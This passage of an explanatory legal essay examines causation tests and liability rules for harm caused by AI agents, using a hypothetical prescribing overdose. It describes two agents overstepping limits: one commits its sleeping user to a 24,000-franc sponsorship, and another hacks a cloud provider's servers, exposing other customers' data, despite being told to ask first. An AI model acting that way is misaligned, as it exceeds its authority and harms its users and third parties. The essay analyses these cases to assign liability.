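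### What "sufficient" means

Fumerton and Kress agree that the NESS test handles overdetermination better than the but-for test, but they find the word "sufficient" ambiguous. In one sense, which they call lawful sufficiency, facts are sufficient for a result if those facts and the laws of nature together guarantee it. Lawful sufficiency is not the same as causation, since a rapidly falling barometer might guarantee a storm without causing it.

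They illustrate the problem with a ship that cannot reach port because a bridge has collapsed into the river. Another bridge has collapsed further up, but the ship never gets that far, so Wright does not count the second bridge as a cause of the delay. Yet its wreckage also blocks the only channel, which is enough to guarantee that the ship will not reach port. By the same reasoning, the second deployer would become a cause of the overdose. Its agent had no cap and would have issued the prescription if the first agent had not, which guaranteed that the patient would take an overdose by the end of the day.

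Wright can exclude the further bridge by requiring causal sufficiency, because the process that would have stopped the ship there never took place. Fumerton and Kress reply that this makes the test circular, because it is supposed to explain what a cause is, but nobody can apply it without already knowing which processes are causal.

*The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers 2020) quotes a later answer from Wright, who describes a causal law as a statement, drawn from experience, that certain conditions, once all present, immediately bring about a further condition. The law runs in only one direction, but Wright's explanation of that direction still uses the word "causes", so the account is still circular. This is a serious problem for a philosophical definition of causation but much less so for a court, because a judge can learn from a pharmacologist that a tenfold dose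 damages the kidneys without first settling what causation is. Fumerton and Kress themselves think the test could be valuable when used this way.

They also consider the complaint that the test produces too many causes. If a railway worker fails to pull a switch and two trains collide, the collision also depended on nobody supervising the worker, so Bill Gates's absence from the signal box counts as a cause. Courts limit this problem by considering only wrongful conduct, and scope of liability excludes much of the rest.

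### Stapleton's alternative

Stapleton, who wanted courts to abandon the substantial-factor test, proposed a "targeted but-for" test. We remove other factors one by one, looking for a point where the harm would still have happened with the defendant's breach but not without it. If there is such a point, the breach contributed to the harm.

The procedure works in the two-source variant. The patient still takes an overdose if we remove one tool's error, but is safe if we remove both. The procedure gives the wrong result in the second-agent variant. If we remove the first agent's prescription, the patient still takes an overdose an hour later. If we then restore the second deployer's cap, the patient is safe, so the second deployer counts as a cause even though its agent issued nothing. Stapleton added a rule against removing a factor that had completely preempted the defendant's conduct. Wright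 objects that we cannot apply this rule until we know which cause preempted the other, which is what the test was meant to find out.

Stapleton also doubted that causation was the real issue in these cases. In a well-known puzzle, one enemy poisons a desert traveller's water, and another, who does not know about the poison, empties the keg. The traveller dies of thirst. Wright attributes the death only to the enemy who emptied the keg. Stapleton thought that once people agree on the facts, any remaining dispute is about responsibility, and that one could hold the poisoner responsible for dooming the traveller.

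Wright's answer is more convincing as an account of how the traveller died, but it does not explain why the law should give more weight to how the traveller died than to who doomed the traveller. Wright accepts that requiring causation is a moral choice, but argues that tort law requires it everywhere, with limited exceptions.

He does not expect jurors to draw up sets of conditions. Under the rule he proposed for the third *Restatement*, they would first apply the but-for test to the breach. If the breach failed that test, they would consider whether it would have been enough to cause the injury without the competing cause. If not, they would decide whether it was a part, however small, of a completed story of how the injury happened. Jurors could follow these steps, but the last one leaves them to decide what belongs in the story.

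### Causes as equations

A structural causal model consists of variables, which record what happened, and equations, which describe how some variables determine others. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl used such models to define when one particular event causes another. Their definition went through several versions, the simplest of which is in Halpern's *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015).

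We can write the two-source variant with five variables, leaving the developer out for simplicity. A is 1 if one tool supplies the wrong dose, and B is 1 if the other tool does. C is 1 if the cap is off, and R is 1 if the clinician approves without reading. O is 1 if the patient takes an overdose. Each variable is otherwise 0. The equation for the overdose is:

O = min(max(A, B), C, R)

The term max(A, B) is 1 if at least one tool is wrong. The minimum is 1 only if everything inside the outer brackets is 1, so an overdose needs at least one wrong tool, a missing cap and a careless approval. In the actual events, every variable is 1.

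An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value and leaves the other equations unchanged. If we set C to 0, the cap stays on regardless of why the deployer switched it off, and O becomes 0. This is a precise version of the but-for comparison.

An event, or a combination of events, is an actual cause under Halpern's modified definition if it meets three conditions:

1. The event and the harm both actually happened.
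2. Changing the event would have prevented the harm, if we may hold some other variables at the values they actually had.
3. No smaller part of the combination meets the first two conditions.

The missing cap, like every but-for cause, meets these conditions without anything being held fixed. One tool's error does not meet them, because if we change A to 0, B is still 1 and the overdose still happens. If we change both to 0, there is no overdose, so the two errors together are a cause and each is part of a cause. Halpern suggests that in ordinary speech we often call parts of causes causes. A lawyer would have to accept this to hold either tool provider liable. Earlier versions of the definition allowed us to imagine that B was 0, which made each error a cause in its own right.

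The second-agent variant needs variables that record which agent acted. F and S are 1 if the first and second deployers left their caps off. P is 1 if the first agent's overdose reaches the patient, and Q is 1 if the second agent's does. The equations are:

P = F

Q = 1 if S = 1 and P = 0, and otherwise Q = 0

O = max(P, Q)

The first agent's overdose reached the patient and the second agent's did not, so P is 1 and Q is 0. If we hold Q at 0 and change F to 0, there is no overdose, so the first deployer's missing cap is a cause. Changing S makes no difference, no matter what we hold fixed, so the second deployer's missing cap is not a cause.

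The definition lets us hold Q at 0, although this may look like cheating because we have to imagine that the second agent does nothing when nothing is stopping it. Halpern discusses the same structure with two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. People explain why Suzy broke the bottle and Billy did not by pointing out that Billy's rock never hit it. The definition lets us keep that fact fixed even when we imagine that Suzy did not throw.

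### How the choice of variables changes the answer

If we leave P and Q out of the second-agent model and write only O = max(F, S), the model no longer shows that one agent acted first. The case of the two deployers then has the same form as that of the two tool providers, and each breach becomes part of a cause.

In the unread-warning variant, different choices of variables can give opposite answers. A simple model has one variable for displaying the warning and one for reading warnings, and the patient is safe only if both happen. In this model, the two omissions together are a cause, and each is part of a cause.

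Suppose instead that we describe two ways the dose could get through. Either the clinic does not look for a warning, or it looks and finds none. In fact, the clinic did not look. If we hold the second possibility at "did not happen" and make the clinic look, the patient is safe. The clinic's omission is now a cause and the tool's omission is not even part of one, which is Wright's answer.

We could equally say that the dose gets through if no warning appears, or if a warning appears and the clinic ignores it. No warning appeared, so by the same steps, the tool's omission is now the cause and the clinic's is not. Both descriptions fit every fact of the case and give the same outcome for every combination of care and carelessness. Fischer's complaint that Wright's argument was reversible therefore also applies to structural models.

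Halpern shows something similar with a forest fire started by both lightning and an arsonist's match. Adding a variable for "match but no lightning" makes the lightning the only cause. He considers this a strength, because the choice of variables reflects which differences we care about. That is reasonable for someone studying fires, but in a lawsuit the tool provider and the clinic care about different things, and each would choose the variables that clear it.

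The definition also differs from the NESS test when contributions are unequal. Halpern imagines that one company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river and another dumps 60, killing the fish. If it took 120 kilograms to kill them, both companies are causes. If it took 80, only the larger polluter is a cause under the modified definition, because the fish would have died even without the smaller discharge. Wright would count both companies as causes. He would describe the larger discharge as "at least 20 kilograms", which is true, and the other company's 60 kilograms are then necessary to reach 80. The same disagreement would arise if an agent accepted a dose once its sources' confidence scores added up to 80, and two wrong sources scored 100 and 60.

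### Combining the two approaches

Baldwin and Neufeld (2004) tried to express Wright's NESS test using structural models. They thought the Halpern–Pearl definition of the time gave counterintuitive results in some scenarios, and that their own was closer to the intuitions behind NESS.

Beckers argues that all three earlier attempts to formalise the NESS test were incorrect, but that the project is sound. Wright distrusts structural equations because people usually combine them with counterfactual definitions of causation. But Pearl describes an equation as a law that gives a variable's value for every combination of values of the variables it depends on, which is close to what Wright means by a causal law. In Beckers's version, a set of values is sufficient for a result if the equation gives that result whatever values the remaining variables take.

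Beckers then requires that the cause made a difference. Under an earlier definition he developed with Joost Vennekens, an event must pass the NESS test in the actual situation, and an alternative to it must fail that test in an imagined one. This is too strict for cases of preemption. If the first agent had not issued the prescription, its inaction would have led the second agent to issue one, so the inaction would also pass the NESS test as a cause of the overdose. The first deployer could then argue that its missing cap made no difference. Beckers weakens the requirement to avoid this result and calls the new definition Counterfactual NESS.

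### Degrees of responsibility

In all these tests, an event either is a cause or is not. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, give each cause a score, using the original Halpern–Pearl definition:

degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the cause decisive. An event that is not a cause scores 0.

If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, no single vote is decisive. If five voters switched sides, the result would be 6 to 5, and each remaining vote for the winner would be decisive. So k is 5, and each voter scores 1/6. If the candidate instead wins by 6 votes to 5, each of the six people who voted for the winner scores 1.

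In the two-source variant, one tool's error becomes decisive once we correct the other's, so each error scores 1/2. The missing cap and the careless approval are already decisive, so each scores 1. The four scores add up to 3, so they are not shares of a whole, and using them to split damages would take a further step. As *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) points out, degrees of responsibility do not behave like probabilities. If all five databases are wrong for the agent that needs three to agree, each error scores 1/3.

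When any one of several safeguards can prevent a harm, each scores lower if they all work than if they all fail. If all four safeguards in the dosing case had worked, any one would have been enough, so each would score only 1/4 for keeping the patient safe. Chockler and Halpern suggest low scores like these as a sign that a system can survive the loss of a component. But all four failed, and correcting any one would have prevented the overdose, so each failure scores 1. The redundancy doesn't lower any supplier's score for the overdose.

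They also define a degree of blame, which accounts for what a party knew before it acted. It is the average of the party's possible degrees of responsibility, weighted by how likely the party thought each situation was. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one has a live bullet, but none knows which one. The marksman with the live bullet has responsibility 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have blame 1/10.

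Suppose a tool provider publishes data without checking them. It thinks that if the data are wrong, three situations are equally likely: an agent relies on the tool alone, the agent also uses another tool with the same error, or a cap blocks the dose. The provider's responsibility for an overdose would be 1, 1/2 and 0 respectively, so its degree of blame is the average, 1/2. Chockler and Halpern note that a court may prefer to base blame on what a party should have known rather than on what it believed. A provider that should have realised that agents use its tool without a cap would then have a higher degree of blame.

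### What a language model may not supply

The NESS test requires causal laws under which the listed conditions guarantee the harm. Fumerton and Kress question this with a bomb that goes off when a radioactive element decays, which could take minutes or thousands of years. Someone plants it in a house, and it explodes after five minutes. Planting the bomb did not guarantee the explosion, so it fails the NESS test but passes the but-for test. If someone else had planted an ordinary bomb, set to go off ten minutes later, planting the random bomb would fail both tests.

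Language models usually choose their words partly at random. Given the same record and instructions, a model might copy the wrong dose on one run and flag it on the next, so the wrong record and the developer's lapse would not guarantee the overdose. The missing cap and the unread approval do not have this problem, because they matter only after the model has produced the dose. Suppose the first agent in the second-agent variant ran on such a model, and the second agent ran on another developer's model that was certain to repeat the mistake. The developer of the first model would then fail both tests, just like the person who planted the random bomb.

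One solution is to treat the random choice as a further condition. Computers generate these choices by a procedure, so if investigators can replay the run exactly, the record, the model and the random choice may together guarantee the wrong dose. It is still hard to say what a more careful model would have done, because a different model would turn the same random number into different words, and there is no obvious way to hold chance constant when comparing the two.

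The equations in a structural model are not obvious when they describe a language model, although Chockler and Halpern think that equations typically are obvious once we have chosen the variables. Our equation contains max(A, B) because we assumed that either tool's error would have been enough for an overdose. But the language model might have copied the dose only because two sources agreed. The equation would then contain min(A, B), and each error would be a but-for cause with a score of 1 instead of 1/2. Nobody can tell which equation is right by reading the language model's code, and the answer may change when the developer updates the model.

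We can average each tool's score over the rival equations, as with blame. If investigators think there is a 70% chance that either error was enough and a 30% chance that it took both, each tool's expected score is 0.65, though this figure is only as reliable as the investigators' 70% estimate.

The parties also have to agree on the variables. Halpern and Pearl accept that a causal claim holds only within a particular causal model, and think that people should argue about which model represents the world better. People would probably soon agree on a model of two rocks and a bottle. In the dosing case, the developer would want a separate variable for the deployer's instructions, which may have discouraged the AI model from querying doses. The deployer would prefer to treat those instructions as background, and the AI model's failure to query the dose as the variable that matters.

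## The view that existing law can sort out the parties

All four lapses in the dosing case pass the but-for test, so causation alone does not determine whom the patient should sue or which of the four parties should bear the loss. Many lawyers think existing law can settle both questions, based on what the parties promised one another and which of them owed the patient a duty of care. On this view, an AI agent complicates the facts but does not require new rules.

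The fullest defence of this view is the legal statement that the UKJT published on 7 July 2026. Six barristers, including Lavy and Munden, drafted the 130-page statement with help from academics and practitioners, according to Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms*. It describes current English law and covers only harm that nobody intended. It does not bind any court, but judges may follow it, since Whittaker notes that courts have often cited the group's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities. Sir Geoffrey Vos, who chairs the UKJT and is the most senior civil judge in England and Wales, argued in his *John Lehane Memorial Lecture* (2026) that businesses will adopt AI more confidently if they know who is liable when it causes loss.

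The UKJT's "foundation model developer" is the developer in the dosing case, and its "application developer" is the deployer.

### Contracts between the suppliers

The UKJT expects contracts to allocate most losses between the companies in an AI supply chain. A supplier can give a warranty, which is a promise that its product meets some standard, or an indemnity, which is a promise to cover another party's loss. It can also cap or exclude its liability. The companies know their own systems better than a judge does, and can adjust their prices for the risk each one accepts. An indemnity can also avoid the causal puzzles, because the parties can agree that a patient's claim triggers payment whether or not anyone finds out which component failed.

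Suppose the clinic has paid the patient €100,000. The deployer had promised to reimburse 60% of any overdose claim, but the developer's standard terms cap its liability to the deployer at €5,000. The deployer therefore pays the clinic €60,000 and recovers at most €5,000 from the developer. The clinic bears €40,000 and the deployer at least €55,000, however a court might have divided the fault.

The deployer is in what A&O Shearman's *AI liability* calls the "squeezed middle". Its customers want protection that it cannot obtain from its own suppliers. Since a few developers supply the models for most agents, a small deployer may have to accept whatever terms they offer. The terms then depend on bargaining power at least as much as on knowledge of the risk.

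None of these terms binds the patient, who never agreed to the €5,000 limit. Under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, an English clinic could not exclude liability for negligently causing an injury even in its own terms with the patient. Contracts between the suppliers therefore mostly determine who bears the loss after the patient has recovered damages. If the clinic is insolvent, the patient needs their own claim against someone else, usually in negligence.

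### Who owes the patient care

A careless defendant is liable in negligence only if it owed the injured person a duty of care. The UKJT thinks this duty is harder to establish further up the supply chain. A&O Shearman recounts the UKJT's example of a radiologist, who owes patients a duty of care whether or not AI helps to read their scans. The company that built the AI tool may also owe patients a duty if it knew or should have known that errors were likely, that radiologists would find them hard to spot, and that they would cause harm.

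The developer of a general-purpose model is less likely to owe such a duty. People can use its model for so many things that it may be hard to show the developer should have foreseen the use that caused the harm. A careless user doesn't have this excuse, since it chose the use. A company that makes a tool for one narrow purpose also knows roughly who will get hurt if the tool fails.

This protects general-purpose developers less than it may seem to. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the UKJT's conclusion concerns harm from unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. A developer that advertises its model to hospitals can hardly call medical use unforeseeable. Vos gives a similar example of a company further down the chain that markets chatbot friends to teenagers without enough control over how they respond to questions about self-harm. The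 company may well be liable, and its marketing would make the danger hard to deny.

The UKJT also thinks that a company is more likely to have assumed a duty if it has issued updates to deal with risks of harm. A&O Shearman finds this surprising because it seems to penalise companies for making their products safer. But the firm points to *Tulip Trading v Bitcoin Association* (2023), in which the Court of Appeal thought it arguable that developers who actively updated cryptocurrency software owed duties to the currency's owners. It adds that a company that stops issuing updates could cause more harm, and would risk being in breach if a court found a duty anyway. AI developers update their models often, so this reasoning could expose them to more claims than the general-purpose nature of the models would suggest.

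Liability is less clear as agents become more autonomous. The UKJT considers it "highly likely" that a developer or deployer, or both, would be liable for harm from an AI system acting autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* takes this to mean that developers face more liability as their systems need less human input. A&O Shearman reports a more doubtful passage, in which the UKJT accepts that courts may struggle to hold providers liable for highly autonomous systems unless tort law develops. The two positions are compatible, because greater autonomy leaves less human conduct to blame downstream but also makes an agent's individual acts harder to foresee. Liability then depends largely on how broadly a court describes the "kind" of act. Anyone could foresee that a prescribing agent might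 get a dose wrong, but probably not the particular series of tool calls that produced the error.

### Answering for someone else's product

Nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system, but the UKJT identified another way that some organisations relying on one could be held liable. A few relationships create a "non-delegable" duty, which means an organisation can hand the work to a contractor but remains liable if the contractor does it carelessly. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), a girl suffered a serious brain injury in a school swimming lesson that an outside contractor ran. The UK Supreme Court held that the education authority owed her such a duty.

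The UKJT gives the example of an NHS Trust, a public body that runs hospitals, buying a diagnostic tool from a developer. If a fault in the tool harms a patient, the Trust cannot defend itself by blaming the developer, even if the Trust took all reasonable steps. It has to compensate the patient and then seek a contribution from the developer under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978. This is probably the best evidence for the view that existing law is adequate, because the patient can sue an organisation they already know, and the Trust, which chose the tool, has to pursue the developer.

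Bishop and Richards-Gaskin note, however, that such duties are rare, and describe the rule in *Woodland* as making one party liable for another's negligence. An AI tool can make a mistake even though its developer built and tested it carefully. It is unclear whether a fault in the tool would make the Trust liable if nobody was negligent. Mishcon de Reya's summary suggests that it might, since the firm reports that a party with such a duty is likely to be liable when AI causes the harm that the party had to prevent.

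Material contribution, which the UKJT would also apply to AI, and non-delegable duties give courts several ways to hold people liable. These doctrines help less in deciding whose conduct matters when an agent has taken fifty steps and one of them went wrong.

### Sorting the harmful step

Yao offers a method for this, based on the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of planning. Bratman thinks people act together when their plans fit, so that each person intends to reach the goal partly through what the other does, and adjusts as the work goes on. Users often treat AI agents as though they share plans with them, although Yao does not think the agents really do. Harm can follow when an agent departs from the plan the user had in mind.

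The framework has three types of interaction: pure tool use, collaborative planning and autonomous drift. Collaborative planning has two forms, depending on whether the human or the agent sets the direction.

| Interaction | Closest existing rule | Who would usually be liable |
|---|---|---|
| Pure tool use: the user controls each step | Product defects and warnings | The supplier, if the tool was defective |
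| Collaboration: the user sets a goal and the agent chooses the means | Hiring an independent contractor | The developer or deployer, unless the user controlled or approved the means |
| Collaboration: the agent advises and the user acts | Professional negligence and negligent misrepresentation | The user, if the system was open about its uncertainty, and otherwise the developer |
| Autonomous drift: the agent adopts an aim that nobody approved | An employee's "frolic" | The developer, under strict product liability |

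A frolic is a substantial departure from an employee's work, such as a delivery driver taking the van to visit friends in another city. The employer is not vicariously liable for a crash on the way. A short detour to buy lunch would usually still count as part of the job.

Yao classifies the particular step that caused the harm, since one incident can move from one type to another. A court would put four questions to the interaction log, the time-stamped record of instructions, tool calls and approvals:

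1. Did a human set an overall goal?
2. Do recorded subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step, as means to an end?
3. Was the step within the agent's declared capabilities and the permissions it had?
4. Did the agent take a high-risk step without confirmation, such as one that was irreversible, affected third parties or had legal consequences?

If an unauthorised step was a means to the user's goal, the contractor rule applies. If nothing in the log connects the step to the goal, or the agent was pursuing a new final aim, the step counts as drift. A high-risk step requires confirmation under either rule, but the risk alone does not determine which rule applies.

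In the Davos case, the log would contain Heyneman's instruction, the agent's messages to people connected with the event, the negotiation, the sponsorship terms and any approvals. The goal he set was to obtain a speaking slot or some meetings. Sponsoring the event was a way of getting in, so it was not drift, although he would never have agreed to it. On Yao's account, a general request for access does not authorise a payment of 24,000 francs. The agent also crossed a high-risk boundary by making a large financial commitment to someone else while Heyneman slept.

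The contractor rule therefore applies, and Heyneman's responsibility depends on whether he controlled or knowingly approved the means. If he did not, the developer, deployer or tool provider may be liable for letting the agent negotiate and agree to payments without a spending cap or a request for confirmation. If he had knowingly given the agent blanket authority to make contracts, he might have to bear part of the loss.

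That is a sensible result, but the analogy with contractors does little to support it. A homeowner is usually not liable for a roofer's carelessness, which is tolerable partly because the injured neighbour can sue the roofer. Nobody can sue an AI agent. Yao addresses this difference by comparing the developer to someone who gave a contractor dangerous tools and put no limits on their use. But a shop that sells a roofer a sound ladder is not normally liable for what the roofer does with it. The Davos supplier looks responsible because there was no spending cap, and a court could treat that as ordinary carelessness without deciding what the agent resembles.

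The same problem arises with drift. An employee on a frolic remains personally liable even though the employer is not. When an agent drifts, Yao turns to strict product liability to find a defendant, but the UKJT thinks this is mostly unavailable for pure software in England. Heyneman's loss was also purely financial, and English and American courts restrict negligence claims for such losses, so his best claim might be under his contract with whoever supplied the agent. Yao's framework is mainly about American law, and nobody has yet tested it against decided cases.

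### The case for looking first to deployers and users

Some people go further and think that responsibility belongs mainly to those who deploy and direct an AI system. This is already close to ordinary practice. In Stanford Law School's *Section 230 Won't Be a Savior for Generative AI*, law professor Mark Lemley thinks that liability generally falls on whoever deploys the technology, though the deployer may then have a claim against the company that trained the model. In American medicine, physicians and clinics are usually the first to face liability, and AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026) reports that AI suppliers have only limited exposure.

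One argument for this position is that the deployer had control. In the dosing case, the deployer switched off the cap, and the developer could not have switched it back on. Another is that the clinic can find out that the patient has taken 5 milligrams for years, which the developer has no way of knowing. The patient also came to the clinic for a professional's judgement, and that judgement seems to serve little purpose if a clinician can approve whatever the agent suggests and then blame the supplier.

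The argument also has an economic version. In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) considers a doctor who chooses to use an AI agent to analyse scans. However good the agent is, the risk also depends on how the doctor uses it. Checking every output would prevent many errors but remove most of the benefit, while checking nothing would be dangerous. If the doctor bears their own losses from relying on the agent too much, they have a reason to find a sensible level of checking. Making the developer pay for those losses would weaken that reason.

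But Herbosch's argument depends on the doctor knowing what the agent does badly. Developers should therefore provide accurate information about the agent's limits, which Herbosch accepts is very difficult when they cannot fully predict its behaviour themselves. For highly complex applications, such as autonomous vehicles, strict liability is likely to be more suitable. Herbosch (2025), in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, concludes that users' accountability should increase with their ability to make informed decisions, and that the developer is generally in the best position to reduce a product's risks. This conclusion is much weaker than the claim that deployers and users should usually pay.

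The argument also covers only losses to the person who chose to rely on the AI. A patient may not even know that the doctor used it. Herbosch's reasoning may show that the clinic should not pass its own loss on to the developer, but it does not show that the patient should be unable to sue the developer.

Even the doctor's choice to use AI may not stay voluntary for long. The UKJT thinks professionals could be negligent for failing to use AI where a competent colleague would have. Its example, as reported by Mills & Reeve, is a radiologist who does not use an affordable system that is highly effective at finding tumours. Once courts expect doctors to use such a system, it will be harder to argue that doctors accepted its risks by choosing it.

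### The learned intermediary and the RISE Act

American product law already has a rule that gives professionals this kind of responsibility. A drug manufacturer normally has to warn the people who take its drugs. Under the learned-intermediary doctrine, it can meet that duty by adequately warning the prescribing doctor, because the doctor is expected to weigh the risks for each patient. In *Centocor v. Hamilton* (2012), the Texas Supreme Court applied the doctrine even though the manufacturer had also marketed its drug to patients.

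Yao extends the doctrine to AI systems for professionals. If a system gives clinicians adequate information about its uncertainty, its sources and the tasks it suits, the clinicians remain responsible for checking its answers. The doctrine does not protect a supplier whose system presents a false answer without that information. It would also fit badly where a warning is accurate but useless. For example, a notice on every screen that "AI can make mistakes" does not help a clinician tell which of the day's eighty prescriptions need closer checking.

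Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed turning a similar idea into a federal immunity. In June 2025 she introduced the RISE Act, U.S. Congress' *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), and the Senate referred it to its commerce committee. LegisTrack's *RISE Act of 2025* explains that the bill would protect certain AI developers from civil liability when "learned professionals", such as doctors and lawyers, use their products to serve clients. Before deployment, the developer would have to publish a model card, which describes the model, and a model specification, which describes how the developer intends it to behave, and keep both up to date. The developer could redact the specification only to protect trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each redaction in writing.

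The Independent reports that the bill excludes self-driving vehicles and developers who act recklessly or engage in misconduct. In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), published by her office, Senator Cynthia Lummis denies that the bill creates "blanket immunity" and emphasises that professionals would still have a duty to verify an AI system's output.

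The disclosure rules would address part of Herbosch's concern, since professionals would know more about the model they were using. But suppose a developer knows that its model sometimes copies implausible doses and could fix this cheaply. If it disclosed the problem without fixing it, it might keep its immunity unless a court considered that reckless. A patient harmed by such a dose would then lose a claim that ordinary negligence law might have allowed, and the developer would have less reason to fix the model.

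### What users can and cannot check

The case for holding users responsible is weaker when they could not have found the error. Tschider (2024) argues that a human in the loop cannot overcome poor design. Mozilla (2025) points out that AI systems are opaque and technically complex, and proposes that lawmakers consider how to address the parties' unequal information as well as how to share liability.

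This objection has limited force in the original dosing case, because the clinician could have noticed the tenfold increase by comparing the prescription with the patient's history, without understanding the model. It would be much stronger if the agent had misread a kidney test on page 90 of the record and chosen a dose that looked normal. The clinic could find that error only by repeating most of the agent's work, which would defeat the purpose of using an agent. The UKJT's test reflects this difference, because the maker of the scan-reading tool is more likely to owe a duty if it should have known that professionals would find the tool's errors hard to detect.

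### The dosing case under existing law

In England, the patient's strongest claim would be against the clinic. The clinic owed the patient a duty, its clinician approved a prescription without reading it, and it is vicariously liable if the clinician was an employee. A claim against the deployer would also be easy to make, because it built an application for renewing prescriptions and the cap suggests that it knew about the danger of an overdose. The tool provider probably owed a duty if it sold its service for checking live prescriptions, but a claim against it would be harder to make if it offered only a general reference database and did not know that agents used it.

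The developer's liability is the least certain. We assumed that the developer was careless, but not that it owed the patient a duty of care. If it supplied the model specifically for clinical work, a court could well find that it did. If the deployer adapted a general-purpose model without telling the developer, the UKJT's reasoning suggests that the patient would probably lose a claim against the developer, even though a better model would have prevented the overdose.

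Under Yao's four questions, responsibility depends on what the approval screen showed. The clinic set the goal of renewing prescriptions, and copying the dose was a means to it. The missing cap left the agent free to proceed, and a clinician confirmed the result, so the agent neither drifted nor skipped a required confirmation. At approval, the agent was recommending and the clinician was deciding. If the screen showed the new 50 milligrams beside the old 5, the clinic would bear most of the responsibility. If it showed only a green tick from the out-of-date checking service, the clinic could argue that the system had concealed the information the clinician needed.

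The patient would probably recover the €100,000 from the clinic or its insurer, and the companies could argue about the rest under their contracts. But that depends on at least one party having been careless. If the wrong dose looked normal, the clinician read it properly, and each supplier took reasonable care, the patient would recover nothing in negligence. The Consumer Protection Act would probably not apply to pure software. Unless a court held the clinic liable under a non-delegable duty, the patient would bear the whole loss. Freshfields quotes the UKJT as saying that without fault "the risk of harm lies where it falls".

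## The view that developers should answer without proof of fault

Strict liability could compensate the patient even if everyone had taken reasonable care, and many of its supporters think the developer should pay.

Making developers pay for harm has support in Washington, though not always without proof of fault. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, want to hold developers financially responsible under existing law. But few American precedents establish how careful a developer has to be or who pays when an agent goes rogue.

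### The case for placing liability upstream

A developer can often make every application built on its model safer at once. Suppose 500 clinics use agents that run on the same model. Each clinic could spend €2,000 on software that flags sudden changes in dose, at a total cost of €1 million. If the developer could train the model to do this for €200,000, leaving the job to the clinics would waste €800,000. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, makes a similar argument in its *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), a model bill for US states. The bill's findings describe developers as best placed to prevent harm because almost nobody else has access to the training data, design choices and test results.

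Negligence law gives developers a reason to take precautions, but mainly those a court would expect. A developer can skip a cheap test that no outsider knows about with little risk of losing a lawsuit. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the harm whether or not it was at fault, so it has a reason to run any test that costs less than the harm it would prevent. As Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) points out, companies would then look for risks before releasing a system instead of after someone gets hurt.

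Proof is another difficulty, because to win in negligence the patient has to show what a careful developer would have done differently. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) summarises discussions among more than 20 members of Singapore's legal community. Some thought it close to impossible for a claimant to pinpoint what had gone wrong inside a trained model. For instance, nobody can state how many examples it takes to train a model "properly", so it is hard to show that a developer used too few. Others thought courts had dealt with similar problems of evidence before and could adapt.

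The Singapore group also considered a case in which possibly nobody was careless. Alice tells her personal assistant agent to ask before taking any high-impact action. She then tells it to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. Her details are in a document held by a cloud provider, whose service is down for maintenance. The agent hacks the provider's servers to get them, which disrupts the service and exposes other customers' data. Identity thieves use the data to steal from some of those customers. In its recorded reasoning, the agent classified the hack as high-impact, but noted that Alice was asleep and the class might fill up.

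Alice gave a sensible instruction, the cloud provider had standard security, and the browser tool worked correctly. The developer and the company that built the assistant might also have tested it reasonably well. A negligence claim could then fail even with perfect evidence. Supporters of strict liability think the companies that chose to sell an unpredictable agent should bear this loss, since the other customers had no part in that choice.

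### Strict liability for catastrophes

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has made one of the best-known arguments for strict liability for advanced AI. He compares training and deploying the most capable systems to activities such as blasting, which American law treats as abnormally dangerous. A company that blasts rock has to pay for damage to a neighbour's house even if it took every precaution. Weil thinks advanced AI also carries serious risks that reasonable care cannot remove. One difficulty is that courts usually reserve the abnormally dangerous category for uncommon activities, and using AI is now very common. But training a frontier model is uncommon, so a court could apply the rule to developers without applying it to everyone who uses a chatbot.

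The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), known as the ARCH Act, would write this comparison into state law. It is another model bill, so it has no effect unless a state legislature adopts it. It covers only developers that use more than 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run, and only catastrophic harm, defined as at least 100 deaths, at least 500 substantial injuries, more than $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption to critical infrastructure. Victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect.

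One overdose is far below these thresholds. But the bill adds up injuries from all of a developer's models over twelve months, so the patient in the dosing case could have a claim if the same failure injured 499 other people. The patient's own injury is the same either way, so the rule makes more sense as a way to deter disasters than to compensate individuals.

The ARCH Act still requires that a frontier model "caused" the harm, and it excludes developers whose contribution was too remote to be a proximate cause. How to apply the but-for test is also less clear when the claimant doesn't have to prove fault or a defect. In negligence, the test compares what happened with what would have happened if the developer had been careful. Liability under the bill doesn't depend on carelessness, so the natural comparison is with what would have happened if the model had not existed. If clinicians working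 by hand would have copied the same wrong doses, the developer could argue that its model made no difference. Removing the need to prove fault may therefore make causation harder to prove.

The Institute's Frontier AI Product Liability Act covers less severe harm and works more like ordinary product law. It treats a frontier model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer, but the claimant has to prove that a defect in the model was a proximate cause of the injury. If a developer fails to produce its test results and logs, the court may assume they would have helped the claimant. Deployers and distributors would share liability if their own conduct was a proximate cause. The bill defines "deployer" broadly enough to include the clinic.

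### The EU Product Liability Directive

The most important law of this kind is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. A 1985 directive continues to govern older products. Member states have until the same date to bring their national laws into line with the new Directive, and a patient would sue under those laws. If a state missed the deadline, the patient could not normally enforce the Directive directly against a private company, although national courts would have to interpret existing law consistently with it where possible.

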